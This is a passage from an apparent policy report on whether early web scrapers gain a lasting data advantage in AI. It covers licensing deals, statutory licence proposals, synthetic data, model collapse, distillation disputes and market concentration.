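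Christian Peukert, in an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, gives an example of data going stale much faster. In a large field experiment, he and his colleagues found that personalised news recommendations lost all their benefit, measured by how often readers clicked, after a day and a half without new data on each reader's clicks. This is good evidence about data from a firm's own users but weak evidence about a pretraining corpus, because records of individual behaviour go stale far more quickly than articles do.

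### Old archives and continuing access

Ageing makes an old archive less valuable, but it also puts a developer that cannot get new text further behind each year. Suppose that a group of sites has long published text of equal value every year, that all text loses a fixed fraction d of its value each year, and that the sites closed t years ago. Text from before the closure then makes up a share (1 − d)^t of the text's total current value, and text published since makes up the rest.

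| Years since the sites closed | Share from old text if d is 10% | Share from old text if d is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |

The two rates are invented, and the evidence on ageing suggests the true rate is low for mathematics and high for fast-changing software. At 30%, an incumbent that copied everything before the closure and nothing afterwards would hold only a third of the value after three years. An entrant that licensed only the new text would hold the other two thirds and be better placed than the incumbent.

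For this reason, Peukert argues that AI developers need a continuous flow of new content. Firms that can pay for licences are best placed to get it, as are firms like Google, whose crawlers few sites can risk blocking. A developer can reduce the need for new training text by having its model look up current pages while answering, but the developer then needs permission to access many of the same closed sites.

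## Do licensing deals shut out smaller developers?

Licences make text expensive for small developers, but there is little sign that they give any single buyer exclusive access. The best-known sellers have each dealt with at least two large AI companies, and their fees are low compared with the cost of training a leading model. Buyers also pay more and more for the right to look up current pages, and an archive copied years ago is little use for that.

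### Who sells, who buys and at what price

Companies announce only some of their deals and rarely publish the terms, so every count is incomplete. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals. News was the most common material, with 26 deals, followed by images (16), academic work (15) and users' posts (14). OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, Google in 6 and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, in 3. Prices are known for only 16 of the deals, which total about $677 million.

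The media commentator Rob Kelly keeps a longer list, which had reached 99 deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Several of the largest sellers appear to have sold more than once.

| Seller | Known buyers | Known prices |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI: $250 million over five years. Meta: up to $50 million a year for three years |
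| Reddit | Google, OpenAI | Google: $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Google, Amazon | Google: $100 million |
| Associated Press | OpenAI, Google | None |
| Condé Nast | OpenAI, Meta | None |
| Le Monde | OpenAI, Meta | None |

The newest of these deals is Condé Nast's contract with Meta, which Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*. Meta had signed seven publishers in December 2025, including CNN, Fox News and USA Today. One of the seven, the magazine company People Inc., describes its contract as "all-you-can-eat" access for a flat fee.

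Most publishers cannot expect such prices. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's deal with OpenAI the exception. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to find them.

The New York Times and other publishers have joined SPUR, a coalition seeking common standards for AI licences, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*. Standard terms would save small developers some legal work, but they might also help publishers hold out for higher prices.

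### From training to retrieval

In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals covered training. By Kelly's count, roughly 40% to 50% now emphasize training, and retrieval (looking up current pages to answer a question) is catching up.

The Associated Press's deal with Google puts its real-time news into the Gemini assistant, according to Wolff, Sholder and Safran (2026) in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Amazon's deal with The New York Times lets Amazon show excerpts through its Alexa speakers and train on the articles. Amazon also has a contract with Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, and pays based on how much it uses (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

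OpenAI needs permission to fetch today's news as much as a start-up does, but it has more money and more users. Users matter because some sellers want customers as well as money. For example, Yelp, which lists local businesses, has a deal with OpenAI that puts a "request a quote" button inside ChatGPT's answers. A new chatbot with few users has much less to offer Yelp.

### Paying by the page or through a collective

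A small developer cannot negotiate with thousands of websites, so several companies are trying to sell access without individual contracts.

In July 2025, Cloudflare introduced pay-per-crawl, which lets a site owner set a price per page. When a crawler requests a page, the server replies with the price instead of the text, and the crawler can repeat the request and agree to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner.

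This removes the cost of negotiating, but a large crawl could still be expensive. At a tenth of a cent per page, 10 billion pages would cost $10 million, and at one cent, $100 million. A developer also pays before it knows whether a page is useful. If it keeps only a tenth of what it buys, each useful page costs ten times the listed price.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard format for stating licensing terms. A site's robots.txt file points to a second file, which says whether AI companies may use the pages and how they must pay, for example per crawl or per answer. The organisation behind RSL also negotiates for publishers as a group and is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective. Yahoo became its first licensee in November 2026, for an AI search engine called Scout, according to *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*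 (Guaglione, 2026).

Yahoo pays one fee for everything in the collective. The amount is secret but depends on revenue. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, says the percentage rises as a licensee's revenue grows, which he thinks will allow new companies to enter the market. Publishers' shares depend on how Yahoo uses their work. Deck (2026), summarizing the same report for Nieman Lab, quotes an example in which a publisher may earn less if a product used its page only to check a fact.

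A fee based on revenue is much easier on an entrant than a fixed sum, because a company with no sales owes almost nothing. But it could become a heavy cost later. The consultancy Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue.

Publishers can also list content on marketplaces where developers pay for what they use. Microsoft opened one in February 2026. ProRata, a start-up, promises publishers a share of the revenue from AI answers, but Kelly said in September that, as far as he knew, it had not yet paid them.

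There is little evidence that small developers use any of these services. Yahoo's licence does not show that a start-up could train a model this way, because Yahoo is a large, established company and its licence covers a search product.

### The case that licences shut rivals out

Two articles for ProMarket, one by the legal scholar Kristelia García and one by the economist Peukert, argue that licensing will concentrate the AI market. Their reasoning depends on four claims:

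- **Good text is scarce.** García argues that AI-written pages are filling the web, so archives from before about 2022 have become far more valuable. Peukert puts more weight on new text, because models go out of date.
- **The deals are exclusive, or close to it.** García describes the main contracts as exclusive. Peukert says that discounts, early access and other special terms can have a similar effect even where a contract allows other buyers.
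- **Only large firms can pay.** Besides the fee, a buyer needs staff to negotiate the contract, check that it is keeping to the terms and prepare the material. García adds that large developers can offer publishers privileged access to their AI tools as part of the price.
- **Models without the text are worse.** Customers therefore choose the large firms, whose revenue pays for the next round of licences.

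García calls the result a "data moat". The argument amounts to foreclosure, which means that established firms keep rivals out by denying them something they need. If any of the four claims is false, rivals can still compete.

#### Is good text scarce?

García and Peukert disagree about what is scarce. This matters to entrants because they can still get many old pages from Common Crawl but would have to keep paying for fresh text, as incumbents would.

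*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a report for the European Parliament, cites research showing that models answer questions about copyrighted books better when those books were in their training data. But in the small-scale experiments by Fan and colleagues, removing more than a thousand news publishers from the training data had no detectable effect on general tests. Developers license news more often than any other content, and the price they pay may therefore reflect its value for retrieval, or a wish to avoid lawsuits, more than its value for training.

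#### Are the deals exclusive?

The known deals are strong evidence that licensing is not fully exclusive. García cites OpenAI's contracts with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp as examples of exclusive licensing, but all three sellers have also made deals with Google or Meta.

Exclusivity is also expensive. A publisher can sell the same archive many times, so an exclusive buyer has to make up for the lost sales. If four developers would each pay a newspaper group $50 million a year, one of them would have to pay at least $200 million a year to be the only buyer. Its rivals could still license other newspapers, so it would need similar contracts with most of the press to deprive them of news.

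Exclusivity is more plausible where one company controls both the content and an AI business. García describes a streaming service that reserves its films and viewing records for its AI partner, then uses the improved recommendations to attract more viewers. This is a real concern about platforms, but it is separate from any advantage gained by scraping the web first.

Peukert's weaker claim is harder to dismiss. Every buyer in the table above is one of the largest technology companies, except OpenAI, which is a leading AI developer. A publisher that sells to both OpenAI and Meta may still refuse to spend its lawyers' time on a start-up, or may quote the start-up the same price. Because the contracts are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether large buyers get better terms.

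#### Can only large firms pay?

Whether licensing deals shut out a smaller developer depends on what it is trying to build. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. At their known prices, licences from News Corp and Reddit would together cost about $110 million a year. All the deal prices that Jia and colleagues found, covering several years, add up to less than the cost of one $1 billion training run.

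A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford some of the best-known licences, although buying from every large publisher would cost far more. A university or start-up with $5 million to spend on training cannot afford any of these licences and would have to rely on open text, a collective licence or an open-weight model.

For a smaller developer, the fixed price is a bigger problem than the average price. The $50 million a year that OpenAI pays News Corp is less than 1.5% of OpenAI's 2024 revenue, which was at least $3.5 billion. The same fee would use up all the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in annual sales.

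#### Do rivals' models suffer?

The argument that licensing deals shut out smaller developers is weakest for training, since Fan and colleagues' small models lost so little, and strongest for retrieval. An AI search engine that cannot fetch current articles will give visibly worse answers about the news. Smaller developers are therefore more likely to be shut out of the market for products that answer questions about current events than out of the market for models themselves.

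Licensing deals could also hurt smaller rivals in court. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn’t the Enemy of AI Innovation, It’s the Backbone* argues that market harm, the fourth fair use factor, is a fundamental problem for AI companies. If judges counted lost licence fees as market harm, every deal Meta or OpenAI signed would help prove that a licensing market exists, and would weaken the fair use defence of a start-up that had copied the same kind of material without paying. Judge Chhabria rejected a claim for lost licence fees in the case against Meta, so for now this is only a risk.

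### Would free copying help small developers more?

If licences burden small developers, one response is to stop requiring them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that researchers have relied on fair use for a decade and could not afford to license the huge number of works they analyse.

Carrier and Slater add in Lawfare that requiring developers to get permission to train on copyrighted work would favour companies that have their own data. Meta's and Google's terms of service already let them train on what people post to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, each of which has more than a billion users. A start-up would have to buy comparable data. Copyright owners might also refuse to license their work to a competitor, as Thomson Reuters could refuse ROSS.

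Carrier and Slater doubt that individual creators would gain much in return. Stability AI, which helped develop an early image generator, was worth about $1 billion and had trained on more than 2 billion images. Dividing the company's entire value among the images' owners would have given them a one-time payment of about 50 cents per image.

The blog Copyhype (2025) replies on behalf of copyright holders that data is expensive even when nobody charges for it, because developers have to collect, clean and store it, which large companies can do more easily. Its main example is Anthropic, which hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project and spent tens of millions of dollars scanning books. Copyhype also blames developers for the lack of a cheap licensing market. Meta, for instance, began looking for book licences but stopped after finding most of the books on a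 pirate site.

Copyhype is right that free copying also favours large firms, but this does not show that charging for text would help small ones, because they would have to pay the licence fee on top of the cost of collecting and cleaning the text. Free copying also lets developers share the work. Common Crawl visits a page once and thousands of people can use the copy, whereas a normal licence would forbid the buyer to pass the text on. Projects that publish their training data, such as the Common Pile, could not use material on those terms at any price.

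The stronger part of the reply is that if owners cannot charge for open pages, more of them may put their work behind a login, where only a company with a contract can reach it. Small developers would then lose access to the text even if courts ruled that training was fair use.

### Licences set by law

Under several proposals, publishers would still receive payment but could no longer choose their buyers. Whether these proposals would reduce a grandfathered advantage depends on what the fee is based on.

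The home repair forum from earlier shows the difference. Firm A copied 100 million posts in 2021, and by 2026 there are 160 million. Suppose a new law requires developers to pay 10 cents for each post they copy from now on. Firm A pays $6 million for the 60 million posts it lacks, while Firm B pays $16 million for all of them. Now suppose the law instead requires each firm to pay 2% of its AI revenue. If Firm A sells $1 billion a year and Firm B $20 million, they pay $20 million and $400,000. The first rule preserves Firm A's head start because the posts it copied in 2021 remain free. Under the second, Firm A pays for using its archive from now on, even though it copied those posts before the law.

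#### One licence for everything

Peukert proposes a blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. A public authority or collecting society would distribute the money to copyright owners. He expects large AI firms to pay most of the fees.

His report for the European Parliament supports the idea with a mathematical model. The value of AI to its users depends on how much text developers may use and how well new work replaces old:

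value of AI = σ^γ × D × μ^m

Here D is the stock of existing works and σ is the share of them that developers may train on. The exponent γ sets how much it hurts to leave works out. μ is the number of new works per year divided by the number needed to make up for ageing, and it cannot exceed 1. The exponent m sets how much freshness matters.

Suppose that 10 million new works a year would keep a collection fresh, but creators who expect no payment produce only 8 million. Then μ is 0.8 and, if m is 0.5, AI is worth about 11% less to its users. A 20% fall in new work is plausible. Peukert cites four studies of stock photo websites that found falls of about that size when the sites allowed AI training or AI-made images. With γ equal to 1, the value would fall by a further 30% if developers also had to ask permission and got it for only 70% of works.

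In the model, a royalty on AI firms' sales pays creators to produce more. The best rate is the lowest that restores μ to 1, because a higher rate raises prices for users without improving the AI models. Peukert then filled in the model with estimates from earlier research and compared four policies.

| Policy | What developers may train on | Payment to creators | Benefit to society per year |
|---|---|---|---|
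| Statutory licence | Everything | Royalty set by an authority | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | Works whose owners agree | Negotiated, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Exception | Everything | None | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with opt-out | Works whose owners have not refused | None | $73.9 billion |

Peukert warns that these figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. The royalties they imply are another reason for caution. Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion and AI firms keep about $2.3 billion, a royalty of nearly half of all sales. In the licensing market, creators receive about $32.2 billion and AI firms keep $1.3 billion, a royalty of about 96%. No known contract sets a royalty close to that, so the model probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary licensing.

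The model is also of little use for judging whether small developers could enter the market. It represents competition by a single number, from 0 for the least competitive market to 1 for the most, and that number stays the same under every policy. Peukert's results imply a value of about 0.99. The comparison therefore starts from an AI market that is already highly competitive, and cannot be used to test whether a statutory licence would make it so.

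Publishers have good reason to oppose the plan. Under the statutory licence, creators would net about $3 million a year in total after the cost of their extra work, compared with about $32 billion in the licensing market. They would also lose the right to refuse to license their work.

Peukert says the royalty is meant to pay for future work, not to compensate owners for past use, so early scrapers would owe nothing on what they have already earned. They would still pay it on every future sale, including sales of models trained on old copies. That would remove most of their legal advantage, since an entrant would get access to the same works at the same rate.

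#### A penalty for exclusive deals

García would intervene only where a publisher sells exclusively. The exclusive contract could run for about six months, after which any developer could use the content at a rate set by law. That rate would be slightly lower than a negotiated one, to encourage publishers to sell to several buyers from the start.

This is a much smaller change than a blanket licence, and it does not interfere with ordinary bargaining. But the biggest sellers already deal with more than one developer, so the rule might rarely apply. A publisher could satisfy it by selling to Google and Meta while ignoring everyone else. García does not discuss past scraping. An incumbent that already had the archive, and could lawfully keep using it, would not need the licence, while an entrant would have to pay for it.

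#### A licence for work that might disappear

Lawmakers could also limit a standard licence to cases where the material improves models, its owners would probably withdraw it from the open web unless paid, and they could not realistically negotiate for themselves. A specialist forum run by volunteers might qualify. A government website would not, because it will stay open anyway, and neither would a newspaper group with its own lawyers. Owners could still leave the scheme and make their own deals.

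The licence would help entrants by keeping useful pages open at a known price. It would not affect the old copies, because it is meant to prevent future losses. Officials would also have to judge which sites were likely to close, and any site that wanted the money would have a reason to threaten closure.

#### India's proposal

In a working paper completed in December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed the most far-reaching scheme, a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could use any work they had lawful access to, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a single collecting body. The committee also wanted the royalties to apply to companies that had already trained commercial models on copyrighted works. Of the schemes described here, only this one would charge early scrapers for past use.

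The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Lawyers are still debating the idea. In *A hybrid path*, Narula (2026) considers whether a compulsory licence could settle the kind of dispute that led the news agency ANI to sue OpenAI in Delhi.

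Unlike the committee, the Delhi High Court held that developing language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. That is a good objection to negotiating with each publisher separately, but a weaker one to a single licence with one fee. Under a single licence, the main question for a small developer would be how high the government set the rate.

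## Can synthetic data replace text that is no longer open?

Synthetic data helps a developer get more out of the text that is still open. It cannot supply facts that appear only on closed pages, unless the model that generates it has already learned them. An entrant can get around that limit by training on a stronger model's answers, but the leading American developers forbid customers from building competing models this way.

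### Four kinds of substitute

In rephrasing, a developer asks a language model, called the generator, to rewrite a real web page as an encyclopedia article, a table or a set of questions and answers, then trains a new model on the results. This still requires real pages, and rewriting may lose detail. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), rewritten documents averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection.

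A generator can also write from scratch. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, gave a generator keywords from Common Crawl and asked it to write textbook chapters on those topics. This method needs almost no human text as input, but the chapters' content still comes from the human text used to train the generator, or from the generator's mistakes.

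When a program can check the answers to a problem, developers can train a model on its own attempts through reinforcement learning. The model attempts the problem many times, the program runs each piece of code against tests or compares each number with the known answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The developer needs no human-written solutions, but it does need problems, reliable checks and a model that already succeeds occasionally, which in practice means one trained on human text. The method suits mathematics and programming much better than history or news. Developers also pay people for specialised material, an expense that incumbents and entrants both face. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put the yearly revenue of Mercor, which hires experts to write training data, at $450 million.

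In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer needs to supply only the prompts, but its model depends indirectly on all the human text that the stronger model learned from. Training on a textbook chapter written by a stronger model is also distillation, so the categories overlap.

### Mixing synthetic text with web text

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison at the AI company Hugging Face that used 21 billion tokens for each model.

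| Experiment | Model size | Synthetic share | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion parameters | 33% rephrased | Predicted text equally well after 5 to 10 times less training, given plenty of data |
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | 100% rephrased | No faster |
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | 100% textbook-style | Notably worse |
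| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 50% rephrased | Averaged 14.3 to 15.3 on twelve tests, against 13.8 for the best web collection |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 100% rephrased | Averaged 12.3 to 15.2, against 13.8 |

Mixtures beat purely synthetic text in both studies, but the best share of synthetic text differed. For rephrased text, Kang and colleagues found that about 30% worked best. Niklaus and colleagues saw gains at every share from 10% to 90%, with the highest scores between 60% and 80%. The studies used different measures, which probably explains part of the difference. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicted ordinary writing, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests made up largely of questions, which rewritten pages often resemble. Rewriting pages as tables raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points but lowered it on a common-sense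 test from 9.3 to 7.7.

The speed-up that Kang and colleagues report may also overstate the benefit of synthetic data, because they compared it with unfiltered web pages. A developer could get some of the same speed-up by filtering the pages. Their larger models also tolerated less synthetic text than their smaller ones. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned up to 7.7 times faster from synthetic data than from an open web collection, but the paper comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation.

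Rephrasing doesn't need a powerful generator, which is the most encouraging result for an entrant. Niklaus and colleagues got slightly better results from a generator with 1 billion parameters than from one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that 8 billion parameters worked better than 3 billion, but 70 billion brought no further gain. Radsch's objection that good synthetic data needs a strong model is therefore weak for rephrasing. Rephrasing is also cheap. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of processor time, which would cost around $44,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour.

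Rephrasing can make even poor pages useful. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web collection with rewritten pages from the lowest-rated part of the web, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Rephrasing would help a project like Comma, which ran short of openly licensed text.

None of these experiments removed the closed sites and then tested whether synthetic text could replace them. An entrant cannot rephrase a medical journal it isn't allowed to read, and a small generator is unlikely to produce the same information without it. Rephrasing works well for a shortage of well-written text but not for a shortage of specialist knowledge, where Fan and colleagues found the clearest loss.

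### How model collapse happens

Model collapse is a decline in quality when models train on text written by earlier models, generation after generation. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), with experiments on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The process has four steps:

1. A first model learns from human text.
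2. It writes the training text for a second model. Some rare facts and phrases don't appear, simply because no sample includes everything.
3. The second model cannot learn what is missing, so it writes text with even less variety.
4. Each later model repeats the loss, until the text contains little except what was most common at the start.

Suppose one human document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and the first model learns this rate exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease from them, and neither can any model trained only on the second model's text.

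*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error besides chance, both from Shumailov and colleagues' analysis: a model may be too simple to represent the real pattern, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. Later generations of models inherit all of these errors and add their own.

### Why keeping the original data helps

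In the process above, each model's text replaces the text before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that if developers instead keep the original data and add synthetic data to it, the error stays below a fixed limit.

To see why, suppose each model learns only one number, the average length of a sentence. The first model estimates it from 1,000 human sentences and is slightly wrong by chance. It then writes 1,000 sentences based on its estimate. A second model trained only on those sentences inherits the first error and adds another of about the same size. If the second model is also trained on the original 1,000, the new sentences are only half of its data, so it adds only half of the new error to its estimate. A third model trained on all 3,000 sentences adds only a third, and so on.

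The table gives the expected squared error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Generation | Trained only on the newest text | Trained on all text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The left-hand figure grows without limit. The right-hand one is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never reaches 1.65.

Later theory mostly supports this result. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. However, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learned from stable sources.

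The main contrary result is strong model collapse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. Kang and colleagues reply that such proofs concern highly simplified models and that the supporting experiments were small. Their own models did not show this effect with rephrased text, but their results with textbook-style text fit the prediction. They tested only one generation of training on synthetic data, so they cannot rule out slower damage over many generations.

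Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions, some of which conflict. Dohmatob and colleagues consider a model collapsed if it stops improving, even if it doesn't get steadily worse like the models in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments.

An entrant would usually face much less risk than the models in those experiments, because it could use a fixed open-weight model once to rephrase pages and mix the results with old web text. The danger is greater for languages with little human writing online. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) points out that generated text can more easily overwhelm a small amount of real text.

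### Is text from before 2023 worth more?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so text collected before 2023 contains very little AI writing. If model collapse were a serious constraint, this text would become more valuable as AI output filled the web. An incumbent's archive would then lose value more slowly than it would from ageing alone, or even gain value. García's claim that archives from before about 2022 have become far more valuable relies on this idea.

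The experiments on mixing make a large premium on clean text unlikely, because models can benefit from a substantial share of synthetic text if they also train on real text. Entrants can also get clean text from Common Crawl's old snapshots, so incumbents would have exclusive use only of the pages that their private crawlers saved.

Model collapse would do more to raise the price of new writing known to be human. Incumbents have none of this writing in their archives, so they would have to buy it from publishers and platforms, just as entrants would.

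### Does synthetic data lower barriers to entry?

The legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey argued in *Synthetic Data* (2024) that synthetic data can weaken firms that dominate markets because they can easily collect data that rivals cannot. If a rival can generate a substitute, or needs to collect less, the incumbent's early start is worth less. Firms would also have less reason to buy competitors for their data, and governments less reason to force companies to share it.

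*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (Cofone, Strandburg and Tilmes, 2026) argues that synthetic data can replace collected data only where people understand the subject well enough to simulate it. The rules of a game and the laws of physics, for example, are available to everyone. The paper's main example is protein folding, where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models learned from public protein structures and known scientific principles. Problems with checkable answers also qualify, since the rules of arithmetic are the same for a start-up as for Google.

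Cofone and colleagues expect incumbents to keep their lead because an incumbent can use any technique that an entrant can and apply it to more data. A larger collection contains more unusual cases, which a generator needs as examples to produce similar ones. It also gives the incumbent a better chance of discovering patterns to use in simulations. Cofone and colleagues concede that extra data may eventually add so little that a smaller firm catches up, but they think this will be rare.

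Cofone and colleagues' argument is stronger for personal data than for web text. They have in mind companies such as social networks, whose user records a rival cannot obtain at all. An entrant training a language model already has most of the old web, and the experiments with small generators suggest that an incumbent's better models give it little advantage in rephrasing text. The entrant also doesn't need to match the incumbent's data if its model is good enough to earn back the cost of entry.

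Cofone and colleagues are more convincing on mergers. Many companies buy others to get a different kind of data, as Google did when it bought the advertising firm DoubleClick. A company cannot generate a kind of data that it has never seen and does not understand.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is the most direct way around a grandfathered data advantage. By paying for a model's answers, an entrant can acquire some of the facts and skills the model learned from pages that have since closed, without visiting those pages.

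Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Academics also distil commercial models for research, and companies mostly tolerate it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic object when someone uses their models' outputs to build a competing product, and treat this as a breach of their terms of service. Toner adds that recreating a competitor's training data this way might also count as taking a trade secret by improper means.

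Distillation cannot copy a whole model. Toner explains that it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer must still carry out the rest. Distillation also yields little text compared with a pretraining corpus. If 150 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 150 billion tokens, 1% of what the Swiss team used to train Apertus. An entrant would therefore still pretrain on open text, or start from an open-weight model, and use distilled answers to teach particular skills.

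### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

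The American government sided with the companies. In a joint cybersecurity advisory that September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese developers and described distillation as the core of their strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation, accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures.

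It is uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Toner told senators in April that it clearly gives them a boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, since Chinese researchers are also innovative. Counts of exchanges cannot answer this because they do not measure how much a model improved. According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. That suggests its managers expected distillation to save time, but does not show how much.

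Distillation may be getting harder. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data to collect, according to EconoTimes. In April, a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of foreign offenders and authorise sanctions against them (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). Maldonado (2026) supports the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Toner warns that measures against distillation can also block ordinary customers. Each restriction that works makes early data more valuable, because it closes off one of the cheapest substitutes.

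### Early scrapers and their own outputs

Companies that trained on other people's writing without asking now forbid others to train on their models' output. The Chinese commentary account 野生编辑部 (2026, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢*), in an essay that calls the founders of Chinese AI companies politically foolish, complains that strong developers call AI training fair learning when they need data but forbid others to learn from them.

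The developers have a partial answer. Their customers agree to terms before using a model, and Anthropic alleges that the distillers also lied about who they were. The alleged fraud is a real difference, but the argument from terms of service is weaker when it comes from a company that disregarded websites' terms when crawling them.

An entrant that respects every developer's terms can still build on open-weight models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged that it had based a product on an open model from Moonshot, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*. If Moonshot distilled Claude, as Anthropic alleges, some of what Claude learned from the early web may have reached Anysphere through Moonshot's model, without Anysphere distilling Claude itself.

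## Has the market become more concentrated, and is early data a cause?

Since 2025, business spending on AI models has become more concentrated, while use of consumer chatbots has become less concentrated. Early data probably explains little of either change, because most of the firms that gained share and most of those that lost it had copied the web before the restrictions. Early data might still keep new developers out altogether, but so might the rising cost of computing power, and the two effects are hard to separate.

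### Shares in three markets

AI developers compete to train the most capable models, to sell other companies access to them, and to attract people to their own chatbots.

Frontier training has no ordinary market shares, because developers train models for themselves and sell only the use of them. The number of developers close to the leader is a rough substitute. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) uses a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to real requests. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and the top model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the fourth-ranked one on a given request.

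Companies usually buy access to a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model for a per-token charge. The report *2026* (2026), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates each developer's share of this spending. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) estimates web visits to seven chatbots.

| Market | Earlier shares | Latest shares | Index, earlier | Index, latest |
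|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' API spending | 2025: Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2026: Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 2,770 | 4,067 |
| Visits to chatbot websites | February 2025: ChatGPT 76.5%, DeepSeek 12.1%, Gemini 5.6% | October 2026: ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | 6,040 | 3,970 |

The index is the sum of squared percentage shares, as in the study of Europe's data protection law. For API spending in 2026, it is:

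55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

Other sellers hold the remaining 5%, which could add at most 25 points to the index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. Both markets are far above that, though one rose to its current level and the other fell.

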